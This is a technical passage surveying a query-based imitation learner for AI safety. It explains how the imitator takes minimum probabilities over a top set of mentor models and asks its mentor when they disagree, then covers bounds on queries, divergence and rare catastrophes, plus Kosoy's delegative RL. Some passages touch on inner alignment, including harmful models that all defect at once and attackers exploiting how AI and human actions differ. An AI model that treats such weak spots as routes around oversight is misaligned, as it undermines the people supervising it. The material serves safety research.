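The imitator starts with a finite or countable class of possible mentor policies, each with a positive prior weight w(π). It updates these weights as described earlier, on the mentor's actions alone, so the posterior weight before step t is

w(π | hₜ) ∝ w(π) · ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ)

where the product runs over the earlier steps k at which the mentor acted.

The imitator then ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. The model in nth place belongs to the top set if

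w(πₙ | hₜ) ≥ α · [w(π₁ | hₜ) + … + w(πₙ | hₜ)]

where α is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With α = 1, only the leading model qualifies. A smaller α admits more models, but never more than 1/α of them, because the model in nth place has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

For each action a, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

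i(a | hₜ) = min π(a | hₜ), over all π in the top set.

It takes action a on its own with exactly this probability. If the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator queries the mentor with the probability that is left over:

θ(hₜ) = 1 − Σₐ i(a | hₜ).

The minimum addresses the problem in the earlier river example, where an imitator had a small chance of doing something the mentor never does. If the mentor's true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the mentor's, so it is zero for any action the mentor would never take.

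In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose that two models have equal weight, and one predicts that the mentor will take the first road while the other predicts the second. The minimum probability across the two models is zero for each road, so for any α up to one half the imitator is certain to ask.

### One step by hand

Suppose that the driver comes to the narrow bridge again, now with three models of the mentor.

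| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of "wait" | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Let α be 0.1. Model A qualifies automatically. Model B needs a weight of at least 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and has 0.25. Model C needs 0.1 and has only 0.05, so the top set is A and B. The lower of their two probabilities is 0.5 for "wait" and 0.1 for "go". The driver therefore waits with probability 0.5, goes with probability 0.1 and asks the mentor with probability 0.4.

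If A is the true mentor, the car waits with a total probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, compared with 0.9 if the mentor drove. A driver who sampled from the Bayes mixture would never ask and would go with probability 0.24, more than twice the mentor's rate.

With α = 0.01, model C also enters the top set. Both minimum probabilities fall to 0.1, and the driver asks with probability 0.8. If the driver asks and the mentor waits, the weights become 0.829 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.007 for C. C's weight is now below the 0.01 threshold, so C leaves the top set and the query probability drops to 0.4. If the driver had acted without asking, the weights would not have changed, and the query probability at the next such crossing would still be 0.8.

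### Theorems 1 to 3

All the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the mentor's true policy is one of the models. Let w be that policy's prior weight, |A| the number of available actions and p(a | h) the mentor's true probability of action a.

Theorem 1 limits the queries:

E[Σₜ θ(hₜ)³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all time, so the query probability must go to zero, but the number of queries can still be infinite. If θ fell in proportion to t^(−0.4), for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps and keep asking forever. In general, if S is the right-hand side, the expected number of queries in the first T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3). This is sublinear, but the mentor has to stay available for as long as the imitator runs.

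Theorem 2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the mentor's true policy is in the top set at every step.

Theorem 3 gives convergence to the mentor. If α < w, then

E[Σₜ (Σₐ |i(a | hₜ) − p(a | hₜ)|)³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12) / (1 − α/w)

where the expectation is conditional on the true policy always being in the top set. It follows almost immediately from Theorem 1. When the true policy is in the top set, every i(a | hₜ) is at or below p(a | hₜ), so the total gap between them is 1 − Σₐ i(a | hₜ), which is the query probability. In the bridge example with A as the true mentor and α = 0.1, the gap is 0.4 for "wait" and 0 for "go", and θ is 0.4.

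Cohen and colleagues point out that these results mean little on their own, because an imitator could match its mentor perfectly by always asking, or satisfy any limit on queries by never asking. They use the three results to bound how far the whole course of events can differ from what the mentor would have brought about, which the next section covers.

Theorem 2 has the simplest proof, which tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. On average, this inverse never increases. If A is the true mentor in the bridge example, the inverse starts at 1/0.70, or about 1.43. After a query, the mentor waits with probability 0.9, which lowers the inverse to 1.21, or goes with probability 0.1, which raises it to 3.43. The expected value is 0.9 × 1.21 + 0.1 × 3.43, which is again about 1.43.

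Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the inverse weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that point. The inverse weight starts at 1/w and would have to reach 1/α before the true policy could drop out of the top set, so the chance that the policy ever drops out is at most α/w. Bengio and colleagues also show that this limit on how far the true model's weight can fall is tight.

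### Why rare queries turn squares into cubes

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with an easier problem, in which a learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time and sees every symbol after predicting it. It forms a top set and takes minimum probabilities as above. Theorem 6 states that the expected sum of the squared leftover probability over all time is at most |X| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |X| is the number of possible symbols and w is the prior weight of the true source.

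To prove this, Cohen and colleagues first take the posterior-weighted average of the n leading models' predictions. The expected sum of its squared errors is at most 6/w + 3, compared with at most ln(1/w) for the full Bayes mixture. With half a million equally weighted models, 6/w is about 3 million and ln(1/w) is about 13.

The average of the leaders does worse because the group of leaders can change. Each model's score is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data so far. When a new model joins the leaders, their combined score is higher than it would have been with the old members alone. The combined score always lies between w times the probability that the true source gives to the data and the full mixture's probability. The expected total of these increases, each measured relative to the current combined score, is therefore at most 1/w.

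The method extends one from Poland and Hutter (2005), *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, for a learner that predicts with the single best model. They showed that such a learner's error bound is exponentially worse than the mixture's, 1/w instead of ln(1/w), and that the errors themselves can differ this much even when every model is a biased coin.

The next step is to bound each model's error using the errors of the averages. The average of the first n models differs from the average of the first n − 1 only through the nth model. If that model has at least a share α of the group's weight, its error is at most 1/α times the combined errors of the two averages. Squaring this gives a factor of α⁻². The top set contains at most 1/α models, so summing over them gives the third factor of 1/α.

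Unlike this learner, an imitator sees what the mentor would do only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues treat the whole history as one sequence of query decisions, actions and observations, and apply Theorem 6 to it. All the models make the same predictions about when the imitator will ask, because the history determines θ, and about the observations, because all of them are paired with the same true environment. They can differ only in their predictions of the mentor's action after a query. The environment can therefore be arbitrarily general, and the imitator doesn't have to model it.

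At a step where the leftover probability is θ, the models' disagreement adds an amount of order θ² to the sum, but only if the imitator asks, which happens with probability θ. The expected contribution is therefore of order θ³. If θ stays at 0.1 for 1,000 steps, a learner that saw every symbol would accumulate 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 towards its limit, while the imitator would accumulate only 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Because the imitator collects evidence at a tenth of the speed, its disagreements can last ten times as long.

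### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a mentor who handles client relations at a travel agency. When one of three clients needs a restaurant, the mentor tells a coworker whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagrammable setting. The mentor chooses each answer at random, and the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible mentors.

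Mistakes can be permanent because clients can quit. A client leaves if some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations more than 100 times as likely as the correct set does. A client who always insists on a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. No client ever quit. The imitator queried the mentor 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, or on about 1.5 per cent of steps. A client calls on only three-eighths of the steps, about 12,300 per run, and on the rest every model agrees that there is nothing to do. The mentor therefore handled roughly 4 per cent of the calls.

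Theorem 1 promises far less. With a uniform prior, w is 1/531,441. There are 17 actions, namely the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing. The bound is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

The sum of cubed query probabilities can't exceed the expected number of queries, which was about 487 over these runs. The bound would permit a query at every step until the imitator had run for about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Theorem 2 is more informative here, because it guarantees that the chance of the true mentor ever leaving the top set is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion.

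One run at step 1,000 shows how cautious the imitator is. For the second client, the leading model gives the answers "no, yes, no, yes" a probability of 2/9, while a rival that differs only on local specialities gives them 1/9. The rival has about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, but this is far above 10⁻¹⁴, so the imitator uses 1/9. The same calculation for the other possible answers gives a query probability of about 0.63 whenever this client calls.

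A rough calculation explains why the imitator nevertheless needed so few queries. If the true probability of "yes" is 1/3, each "yes" from the mentor doubles the odds of the rival value 2/3, and each "no" halves them. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, three answers halve the odds once. The rival's weight falls below 10⁻¹⁴ after 46 to 47 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients therefore need about 420 answers, not far from the 487 observed. In this example, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, although the theorem allows it to grow with the cube of 1/α.

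The mentor acts in only three situations in this example, and they recur throughout the run. The example shows that the algorithm can ask the mentor far less often than its bound allows when a modest number of clearly different models includes the true one. It doesn't test the general case, in which no situation repeats.

### The price of a low prior weight

Theorem 3 requires α to be below w, so the factor α⁻³/w in the bounds is always greater than 1/w⁴. In the travel example, setting α = w/100 leaves up to a 1 per cent chance of losing the true mentor and still gives a bound of about 3 × 10³¹. For the earlier mentor whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, 1/w⁴ is about 10¹²⁰⁴, whereas the Bayes mixture's total prediction loss is about 693. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing. They don't know whether it can be improved, and say they may have missed a better result.

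In the worst case, the number of queries has to depend on 1/w. Cohen announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case. There are N equally weighted models, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. On one unknown day, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action. On every other day, just one wrong model disagrees with the rest. Each day the agent sees one model disagreeing with all the others, and it can't tell whether that model is wrong or the only correct one. It therefore has to ask almost every time, which takes about N = 1/w queries. Cohen agreed, and added that the proved bound is worse than this. The worst-case number of queries therefore lies between 1/w and 1/w⁴.

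Cohen also considered the hard case preposterous as a description of the real world. If an agent first had to predict a particular paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true one would probably get it wrong and lose weight at once. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The paper makes a similar informal argument for letting the mentor act alone for the first N steps. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. But if the wrong models err one at a time, each on a different day, that weight hardly rises. Christiano replied that an argument that relies on this early phase needs a theorem about it, and neither the paper nor the discussion contains one.

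Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a better bound in the same discussion. It assumes two actions and deterministic models. The designers must also know a lower limit δ on the true model's prior weight and an upper limit ε on the combined prior weight of all harmful models. The agent discards every model with a weight below δ. It takes an action if the models that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all remaining models agree on it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

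Under this rule, the agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight until that weight is comparable to ε. After that, each answer removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first phase takes about 10 queries and the second takes up to about 1,000.

Christiano accepted the argument for mentors without randomness and expected a figure of order (ε/δ)² for mentors with randomness. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum. Even if the extension works, the saving depends on ε/δ being small, and Christiano thought that ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The question of how much weight harmful models might have underlies the later discussion of hidden optimisers.

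### Choosing α

The guarantees require α to be smaller than w, and Cohen and colleagues recommend making it a few orders of magnitude smaller. But designers can't know w without knowing which policy is the mentor's, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need to learn it. So designers have to guess, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance because everything depends on the prior.

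If the guess is too high, the protection can disappear. Koen Holtman, who also took part in the forum discussion, considered 10¹⁰ equally weighted models that have made identical predictions so far. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10⁴ of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, so the true policy has about a one in a million chance of being included. If it is left out and the other models all turn harmful at the same moment, the imitator follows them without asking. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains every model, and the true policy's disagreement triggers a query.

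A guess that is too low leads to extra queries. Each tenfold reduction in α multiplies the theorem's bound by 1,000, but in the travel agency example it adds only about 10 answers per client, by the rough calculation above. Designers who expect their models to be as easy to tell apart as the agency's can therefore choose a very small α without adding many queries.

Bengio and colleagues used the same top set in a guardrail, which blocks any option that is too dangerous according to at least one model in the set. They tested different values of α with an agent that chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards and dies in an explosion if a reward is too high. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward.

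In this experiment, an episode ended when the guardrail blocked every option. The imitator would instead ask its mentor, so excessive caution would take up the mentor's time but wouldn't stop the imitator's work.

### When no model is right

If the mentor's true policy is not among the models, none of the three theorems applies. The rule for asking detects uncertainty about which model is right, but not the possibility that all of them are wrong, so it may fail just when the imitator needs help. For example, if the imitator has only models A and B, the answers of the earlier mentor, who waits at the bridge 70 per cent of the time, move the weight to B. With α = 0.01, B will typically be the only model left in the top set after several dozen answers. There is then no other model to disagree with B, so the query probability is exactly zero. The imitator never asks again, its weights never change,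 and it waits half the time from then on.

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They find it plausible that the imitator would be safe if the closest model in the class rarely caused the relevant bad events, but they don't prove it. Such a proof also wouldn't help much in the bridge example, where the closest model goes in front of oncoming cars more often than the mentor does.

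No later work appears to have improved the rate in Theorem 1 or removed the realizability assumption for an imitator with one unbroken history in a general environment. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) restates the 2022 bound on queries unchanged. It describes the imitator as the only agent for which there is a proof that, with high probability, it never overestimates the mentor's probabilities.

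Other research relaxes some of these conditions but keeps others. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) drops realizability, since a robot, for example, may be physically unable to copy a human exactly, but it doesn't cover learning from a single history. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) limits the number of queries to a noisy mentor, even when an adversary changes the environment's dynamics, but the learner has many episodes of fixed length. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also works in episodes. Plaut and colleagues need neither resets nor a prior over mentors, but they assume the agent can judge how similar its present state is to earlier ones. Ebtekar and Cohen return to a prior over countably many models, but of the environment rather than the mentor.

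### Computing the top set

If the class consists of programs that run in linear time, the imitator is computable in principle, but in practice nobody can run every short program to find out which ones still fit the mentor's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. A good approximation to the posterior can leave out a model with one four-millionth of the weight, but in the travel agency such a model determined what the imitator did.

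An obvious substitute is to train several neural networks on the mentor's actions and ask the mentor for help when the networks disagree. In 2019, Kunal Menda and colleagues built an imitator that, among other safeguards, defers to its mentor when the networks in an ensemble disagree enough. Cohen and colleagues report that it was more robust as a result, although the experiments used environments that restart.

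In the forum discussion, Vlad Mikulik raised the danger that the networks may all be wrong in the same way, since networks with the same architecture and training data may share odd errors. Cohen agreed, and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* treats a practical approximation as an open question. It suggests that an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but does not endorse using one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of model.

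## How closely events follow the mentor's

The first three theorems compare the imitator's actions with the mentor's, but someone who leaves an imitator in charge usually cares more about what happens as a result. Cohen and colleagues note that imitation is easiest to define as choosing the actions the mentor would choose, but that its purpose is for events to unfold as they would have with the mentor in charge. Their last two theorems are about events.

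### One early error

Suppose an agent takes over a sales representative's email and insults an important client in its first message. From the second message on, it writes exactly what the representative would write to an insulted client, so its imitation is perfect when measured from the current history. One mistake in 1,000 messages is an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the rate keeps falling as the correspondence continues. But the agent spends the other 999 messages apologising, when the representative would have spent them negotiating a contract.

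More often, the first error leads to others, as it does in behaviour cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the damage can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. This can happen even when the mentor and the surroundings are smooth, deterministic and stable, if the learner is limited to simple, smooth policies. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10 per cent per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. With discrete actions the growth is at most polynomial, and sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent exponential growth in the continuous case too.

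Even without such drift, convergence is not enough for events to follow the mentor's course, as the example of the insulted client shows. The agent's errors have to be small over its whole life, including the first day.

### Fairness

Unlike the first three theorems, the theorems about events assume fairness. Cohen and colleagues call an environment fair if its response to an action doesn't depend on whether the agent or the mentor chose that action or any earlier one. A mentor is fair if its choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions. Roughly, neither has access to the record of queries.

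The environment is unfair if a client replies warmly to the representative but curtly to an identical message from a program. Queries can also have side effects. If a driving agent takes ten seconds to consult its mentor at a junction, the light may change. The mentor is unfair if it pays less attention after a long time without queries, or drives more cautiously after watching the agent drive.

Even slight unfairness can ruin the comparison. Suppose that clients never leave the representative, but one in a hundred leaves after learning that a program wrote the message. Then only the imitator can lose a client, even if it copies the representative's messages exactly. A shared email account would restore fairness, but only by hiding from clients who is writing to them.

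Cohen and colleagues reply that if the environment treats identical actions differently, it is unclear what imitation accomplishes. It is reasonable for a theorem not to cover this case, but the case will often arise in real environments. In the discussion under michaelcohen's announcement of the work, Vanessa Kosoy noted that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

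### The divergence between two histories

Theorem 4 compares two probability distributions over the first t steps of actions and observations. One arises when the imitator runs, with its queries, and the other when the mentor makes every choice. Both are conditional on the mentor's true policy always staying in the top set. Let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1, |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12). If the environment and the mentor are fair and α < w, then

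KL(imitator's history ‖ mentor's history) ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The proof adds up the divergence one step at a time. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action a is at most the mentor's, p(a). The imitator queries the mentor with probability θ, which adds θ · p(a), so the total probability of a is at most (1 + θ) · p(a). In the earlier bridge example, where θ was 0.4, the car goes with probability 0.14, which is 1.4 times the mentor's 0.1.

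The divergence at a single step is therefore at most ln(1 + θ), which is no more than θ. Fairness ensures that the environment's responses add nothing, so the divergence between whole histories is at most the expected number of queries, apart from corrections involving α/w. That number grows no faster than t^(2/3). The single-step bound can be loose. At the bridge, for example, the divergence is only 0.008, while θ is 0.4.

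Because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the average divergence per step goes to zero, but the total may still grow without limit. Someone who read the whole record could then become more and more certain that an imitator produced it. In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano asked how much training data would bring the divergence between histories down to a chosen small number, and michaelcohen answered that no amount would bring this bound to zero.

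This divergence takes the imitator's distribution first, the order that matters more for safety, because a finite bound then rules out events that only the imitator would cause. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* relies on the same property and contrasts it with measures based on the difference between two probabilities, which barely change when a probability rises from zero to one in a million.

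Omissions add much less to the divergence in this direction. Suppose the mentor checks the car's brakes on any given day with probability 0.01, and an imitator never does. This adds only about 0.01 to the divergence each day, or 10 over 1,000 days. But the mentor would go 1,000 days without a check with a probability of about 1 in 23,000, while the imitator is certain to do so. In general, making an event certain when the mentor would cause it with probability q requires a divergence of at least ln(1/q). A bound on divergence therefore protects against an unlikely event only if the bound is small compared with ln(1/q).

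### Events the mentor almost never causes

Theorem 5 deals with unlikely events directly. Let B be any event in the first t steps, such as the car ending up in the river, and let q be its probability if the mentor always acts. Let p be the probability, under the imitator, that B happens and the mentor's true policy stays in the top set throughout. If the environment and the mentor are fair, then

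p ≤ t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³, where x = t²s / (27q)

For very small q, the right-hand side is close to t²s / (ln(1/q))³. It goes to zero as q does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the mentor is also unlikely under the imitator.

The proof first multiplies the factors 1 + θ from every step of a history, which shows that any history is at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θₜ) times as probable under the imitator as under the mentor. If an event required the car to go at ten crossings like the one above, this product would be 1.4¹⁰, or about 29.

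The difficulty is that Theorem 1 limits the query probabilities only on average over all histories. A bad event may consist of just those histories in which the imitator was unusually uncertain for an unusually long time. If these histories have a total probability of p, the average sum of θ³ within them can be as high as s/p. Working this through gives

q ≥ p · exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3))

and solving for p gives the theorem. The guarantee weakens so much because the proof has to allow for an event that coincides with prolonged uncertainty.

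### The numbers in a small case

Take an agent with two actions and a mentor whose true policy has a prior weight of w = 0.01. Let α be 0.001 and t be 1,000 steps. Then

s = 2 × 10⁹ × (2,400 + 12) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹²

The cube root of t²s is about 1.69 million. The bound is below 1, and so useful to the designers, only if the mentor's probability of the event is below roughly e^(−1.7 million), which is about the chance of tossing 2.4 million heads in a row.

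The proof also gives a simpler bound that is much stronger here. Since θ is never more than 1, each step at most doubles the probability of a history, so p ≤ 2ᵗ · q. The table shows how unlikely the event must be under the mentor for each bound to guarantee a given limit on p.

| Limit on the imitator's probability, p | Mentor's probability needed for Theorem 5 | Mentor's probability needed for the doubling bound |
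|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^(−1.7 million) | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 0.1 | e^(−3.6 million) | 10⁻³⁰² |
| 0.01 | e^(−7.8 million) | 10⁻³⁰³ |
| 0.001 | e^(−16.9 million) | 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

Theorem 5 becomes the stronger of the two only after about 14 trillion steps, or about 460,000 years at one step per second. Theorem 4 has the same weakness. It limits the divergence to about 2.1 million in this case, while the doubling argument limits it to about 693.

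Nobody can tell whether a person would do something with a probability of e^(−1.7 million) or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a mentor decided each of 1,000 steps by tossing a fair coin, any exact sequence of its actions would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is far too high for Theorem 5 to apply. The theorem is therefore a qualitative guarantee, and designers cannot use it as a safety margin. It does imply that an event with zero probability under the mentor also has zero probability under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set.

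That restriction weakens the overall guarantee. The true policy may leave the top set with probability up to α/w, which is 10 per cent here, and neither theorem limits what the imitator does afterwards. So even for an event the mentor would never cause, the guarantee is only that its probability is at most 10 per cent. Setting α to 0.00001 would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, but Theorem 5 would then require events rarer than e^(−169 million).

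The bound gets worse without limit as α shrinks, even though a smaller α makes the imitator ask more often. An imitator that always asked would reproduce the mentor's behaviour exactly, so at least part of the bound's weakness must come from the method of proof. The imitator may be much safer than the theorem shows.

### Why very rare events matter

Earlier guarantees for imitation, including those for DAgger, assume a fixed upper limit on the loss at each step. If that limit is 1, raising an event's probability by one percentage point adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss, whether the probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent or from one in a billion to 1 per cent.

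Cohen and colleagues consider the second change far more alarming. People tolerate events with a one in ten chance, because such events happen and people carry on. Events with a one in a hundred chance can be worse, but in a world largely run by people, most devastating events are less likely than that. An event with a one in a billion chance has no comparable limit on how bad it might be. If a mentor would never cause some event, the mentor might have an arbitrarily good reason to avoid it. A loss function should therefore allow for larger losses as an event's probability under the mentor falls.

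The argument makes sense for a competent mentor who understands the dangers. But rarity is only a rough sign of harm. Almost any exact route through a city is rare, and most are harmless. A mentor may also fail to take an action that could be useful because the mentor has never thought of it. An imitator that preserves the mentor's probabilities misses these opportunities as well as avoiding disasters.

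Theorem 5 doesn't require losses to be bounded, but it doesn't keep the expected loss small if losses grow quickly with rarity. Its bound falls as the inverse cube of ln(1/q), so the bound for an event with probability 10^(−2,000,000) is only about eight times smaller than for one with probability 10^(−1,000,000). If the rarer event is a thousand times worse, the bound allows a larger expected loss. By contrast, results that assume bounded losses can give usable figures when the worst loss is moderate and the environment restarts.

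### Events the mentor causes now and then

If a human mentor has a 1 per cent chance of a serious crash within 1,000 steps of driving, the theorem does not rule out that the imitator is certain to crash.

Christiano asked for a more useful result, a proof that the probability of catastrophe under the imitator is at most 1 + ε times the mentor's. With ε = 0.1, an imitator of a driver with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would have a risk of at most 1.1 per cent. He expected the number of queries to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but had not proved it. The closest proved bound had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on the prior weight of the true policy. Cohen was 75 per cent confident that this gap came from the proof technique and not the algorithm.

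The travel agency experiment gives some evidence about events of this kind. The mentor could occasionally lose a client through an unlucky series of recommendations, so Theorem 5 gives no guarantee against this. The 20 runs in which no client quit are encouraging but not precise evidence, since an imitator with a 5 per cent chance of losing a client in each run would still lose none in 20 runs more than a third of the time.

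For some dangers, the factor 1 + θ alone gives a practical limit. Suppose the mentor's chance of choosing a fatal action is at most one in a billion per step in every possible situation. Then, while the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's chance is at most two in a billion per step, or two in a million over 1,000 steps.

This limit requires the mentor to be safe in every situation the imitator might reach, including those the mentor would have avoided. For example, a driver may have a good safety record because they stay at home when the roads are icy. If they would crash once in a hundred steps on ice, an imitator that is already driving on ice may crash up to twice as often, and asking the mentor for help would not remove the danger of the ice.

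## Regret guarantees in environments with traps: delegation and asking for help

The bounds for the imitator are too loose to limit how much reward it loses over a long run, and an imitator has no way to improve on its mentor. Two other constructions bound regret relative to the mentor's run, so the regret includes all the reward lost because of a crash on the first day. Vanessa Kosoy's agent uses rewards as well as a mentor and can outperform the mentor. The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues doesn't observe rewards, but it can handle infinitely many states. Neither construction covers general environments.

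### How delegation works

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can hand any single decision to its mentor (the "advisor"). The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each one consists of a finite MDP and a policy that the mentor follows in it. All the hypotheses have the same states and the same reward in each state, but they may differ in where actions lead and in what the mentor does. Kosoy assumes realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true.

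In this setting, an action is safe if it doesn't lower the best attainable value in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Driving onto a rotten bridge is unsafe, but an action that causes a flat tyre and delays the driver by a day is safe, because one day is a vanishing share of a long enough working life.

In every state, the mentor must take only safe actions and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε, where "optimal" means optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane.

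The agent uses a version of Thompson sampling, which tries everything when the agent has no help. At the start of each interval of m steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and plans to follow that hypothesis's optimal policy until the interval ends. It takes a planned action only if the mentor has a positive probability of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. After each step, it updates the weights and permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

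Since the mentor takes only safe actions, any action that passes the test is safe, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out for itself whether an action leads into a trap.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose that under each of two hypotheses the mentor knows the right road and takes it. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, it plans to take a road that the mentor would never take if the other hypothesis were true, so it asks the mentor. The mentor's choice then reduces the weight of the false hypothesis to zero, so one query is enough to solve the problem.

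The agent can surpass its mentor because the mentor only has to act optimally some of the time. Suppose three roads lead out of town and one crosses the rotten bridge. The mentor avoids the bridge and tosses a coin to choose between the other two roads, which give rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 a day. The mentor averages 0.6 a day, as would an imitator. Kosoy's agent learns that the mentor uses both roads, finds out for itself which gives the higher reward, and ends up getting close to 0.9 a day.

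### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, as the best possible expected discounted reward from the start minus the agent's. No mentor can beat the best possible policy, so a bound on this regret also limits the regret against the mentor's own run. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant times

ηN + τ/m + √((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η) + (1 − γ) · m · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / η²

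The term ηN allows for the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The agent discards hypotheses at most N − 1 times, and each time the chance of discarding the true one is at most η. The imitator's chance of losing the mentor's true policy, α/w, has the same form, since with N equally weighted models it equals αN.

The term τ/m covers recoverable errors, each of which can lose roughly τ steps' worth of reward. *More precise regret bound for DRL*, one of Kosoy's forum posts, relates τ to how quickly the environment mixes under the optimal policy. For example, if the influence of the starting point shrinks by a tenth at every step, τ is at most about 20.

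The square root accounts for the reward lost in intervals when the agent follows a wrong hypothesis. The agent can lose much reward in such an interval only if the results also help it distinguish the hypotheses, which reduces its initial uncertainty of ln N.

The last term comes from the queries, because the mentor may act safely but badly when it takes over. The agent asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each answer is informative. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain from a query is at least of order ηε, which limits the expected number of queries to about ln N/(ηε).

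Setting η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4) makes all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4). A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the total regret grows as H^(3/4). The number of queries grows as H^(1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires only ten times as many queries.

The other factors are less encouraging. For any single hypothesis, the bound on regret is a constant times

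[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and τ and the unspecified constant are both 1. The bound then falls to 0.1 only at a horizon of about 550 billion steps, or about 17,500 years at one step per second. Over that horizon, the agent makes at most 3.3 million queries with probability at least 0.8, which is about six queries per million steps. The bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5, and ten unknown yes-or-no facts about the roads require 1,024 hypotheses.

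The designers have to choose γ in advance, because η and m depend on it. Such a choice is hard to avoid in an environment with traps. If a single fixed agent has a 1 per cent chance of ever wrecking the car, it loses on average about 1 per cent of all future reward, however long the future is, so its regret grows linearly. Kosoy's guarantee covers a family of agents. Those built for longer horizons need stronger evidence to discard a hypothesis, so their chance of a fatal error is smaller.

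### What the mentor has to know

Kosoy's first version placed fewer limits on the environment and more on the mentor. In the forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the environment is general and only the mentor knows the rewards. The mentor may make mistakes, but it must prefer better actions, and the strength of this preference, β, must increase with the horizon t.

A comment under the post explains that β must grow faster than t^(2/3) for the total losses from acting alone and from imperfect answers to go to zero. The agent acts alone when it expects this to lose less than about 1/(βt^(1/3)) over its whole future, so t such decisions lose at most about t^(2/3)/β. It also asks for help about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β from each imperfect answer, which again totals about t^(2/3)/β.

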